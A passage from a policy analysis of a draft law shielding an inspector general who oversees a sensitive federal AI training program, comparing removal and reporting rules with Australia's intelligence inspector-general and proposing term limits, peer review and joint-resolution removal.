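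Under the general law, an IG must describe budget interference in the next semiannual report. The report covering October 1 could reach Congress as late as May 30, 241 days later. An IG may write to Congress sooner, as Hodge did at the FHFA, but that was only a day before the new fiscal year.

| Attempt | What Congress holds on day 30 under the draft | What it holds under present law |
|---|---|---|
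| E-mail without notice | The case files since day 0, and probably a court ruling | A list of open work, if the acting IG sent it |
| Notice plus leave | The case files, the reasons, the finding of a threat, and answers from the IG and the deputy | The reasons, the finding and the list |
| Loyal acting IG | The case files up to that day, and a second informant who stays | The President's explanation of his choice |
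| No money | The exact shortfall and a halt to training, with the case files still sealed | Whatever the IG chose to write |

### Australia's inspector-general

Australia gives its inspector-general stronger protection against dismissal, though its legislature receives less information. Under the *Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act 1986*, the Governor-General appoints the inspector-general for up to five years, after the Prime Minister has consulted the Leader of the Opposition. The Governor-General may end the appointment for misbehaviour, incapacity, or a few specific events such as bankruptcy. The Governor-General acts on ministers' advice, so the government in effect decides, but it can't dismiss the inspector-general merely because it has lost confidence in them.

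The findings go mainly to the agency heads and the responsible ministers. Parliament receives an annual report from which the government may cut secret passages. The Leader of the Opposition gets the complete version and must keep those passages secret. Parliament's intelligence committee was set up without the power to review particular operations.

An e-mail about "changing priorities" would therefore fail in Australia on day 0, because it gives no lawful ground. But if a government found a ground, or underfunded the office, nothing would send the open cases to anyone in Parliament. The Australian office depends on ministers acting on bad news about their own agencies, which they probably will if they didn't know of an abuse but probably won't if they approved it.

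The rule on removal would be hard to copy because American doctrine holds that the President must be able to dismiss executive officers, and Australia has no counterpart to it. The two roles for the opposition are easier to borrow. The draft already gives the files to the senior minority member of each committee. Congress could also have its leaders recommend candidates for IG, as they do for Comptroller General, without binding the President.

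### An unaccountable official in a critical program

The strongest objection to the draft is that it puts a powerful, unelected official inside the most sensitive program in the country. An IG may be incompetent, partisan or a foreign spy. Under these clauses, that person's quarrel with the President could lead to secret files going to politicians and to training being interrupted during a race with China. Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* applies here, because voters can't punish an IG for wrecking a good project the way they can punish a President for a bad one.

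The draft protects the office and its records more than the person. If the IG turns out to be a spy, the President can send the IG home within the hour by finding that the IG poses a threat. The deputy then takes over and training continues. The IG can't issue orders, publish anything or block funding by refusing to sign.

Three additions would deal with an IG who is merely bad at the job:

- **A single six-year term.** It would outlast any one presidential term, and an IG who can't be reappointed has no reason to please the next President. It also removes a poor IG without anyone having to prove misconduct. The term sets only a maximum, so it doesn't limit the President's power of removal.
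- **Peer review.** IGs must already publish the results of other offices' reviews of their work, along with any recommendations they haven't carried out. For this office, cleared reviewers from GAO and another IG's office should check every two years whether its findings were accurate, its requests reasonable and its files secure. The project's head and the committees should both get the review. The Integrity Committee is too slow to do this job.
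- **Removal by joint action.** At agencies run by boards, dismissing an IG takes the written agreement of two-thirds of the members, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress can't demand a similar vote before the President acts, because *Myers* forbids it. But a joint resolution could waive the 30 days when both branches want an IG gone at once. It would have to pass both chambers and go to the President, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) doesn't let a committee change legal rights by its own vote. Congress could remove the second informant by joint resolution for listed causes, as it can the Comptroller General.

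These additions don't help employees under investigation, whose unproven cases would reach politicians during a political fight. Giving the files to four leaders first limits the harm, and the draft could also require the committees to return the file of anyone the office later clears. Some employees would still lose their reputations over false accusations.
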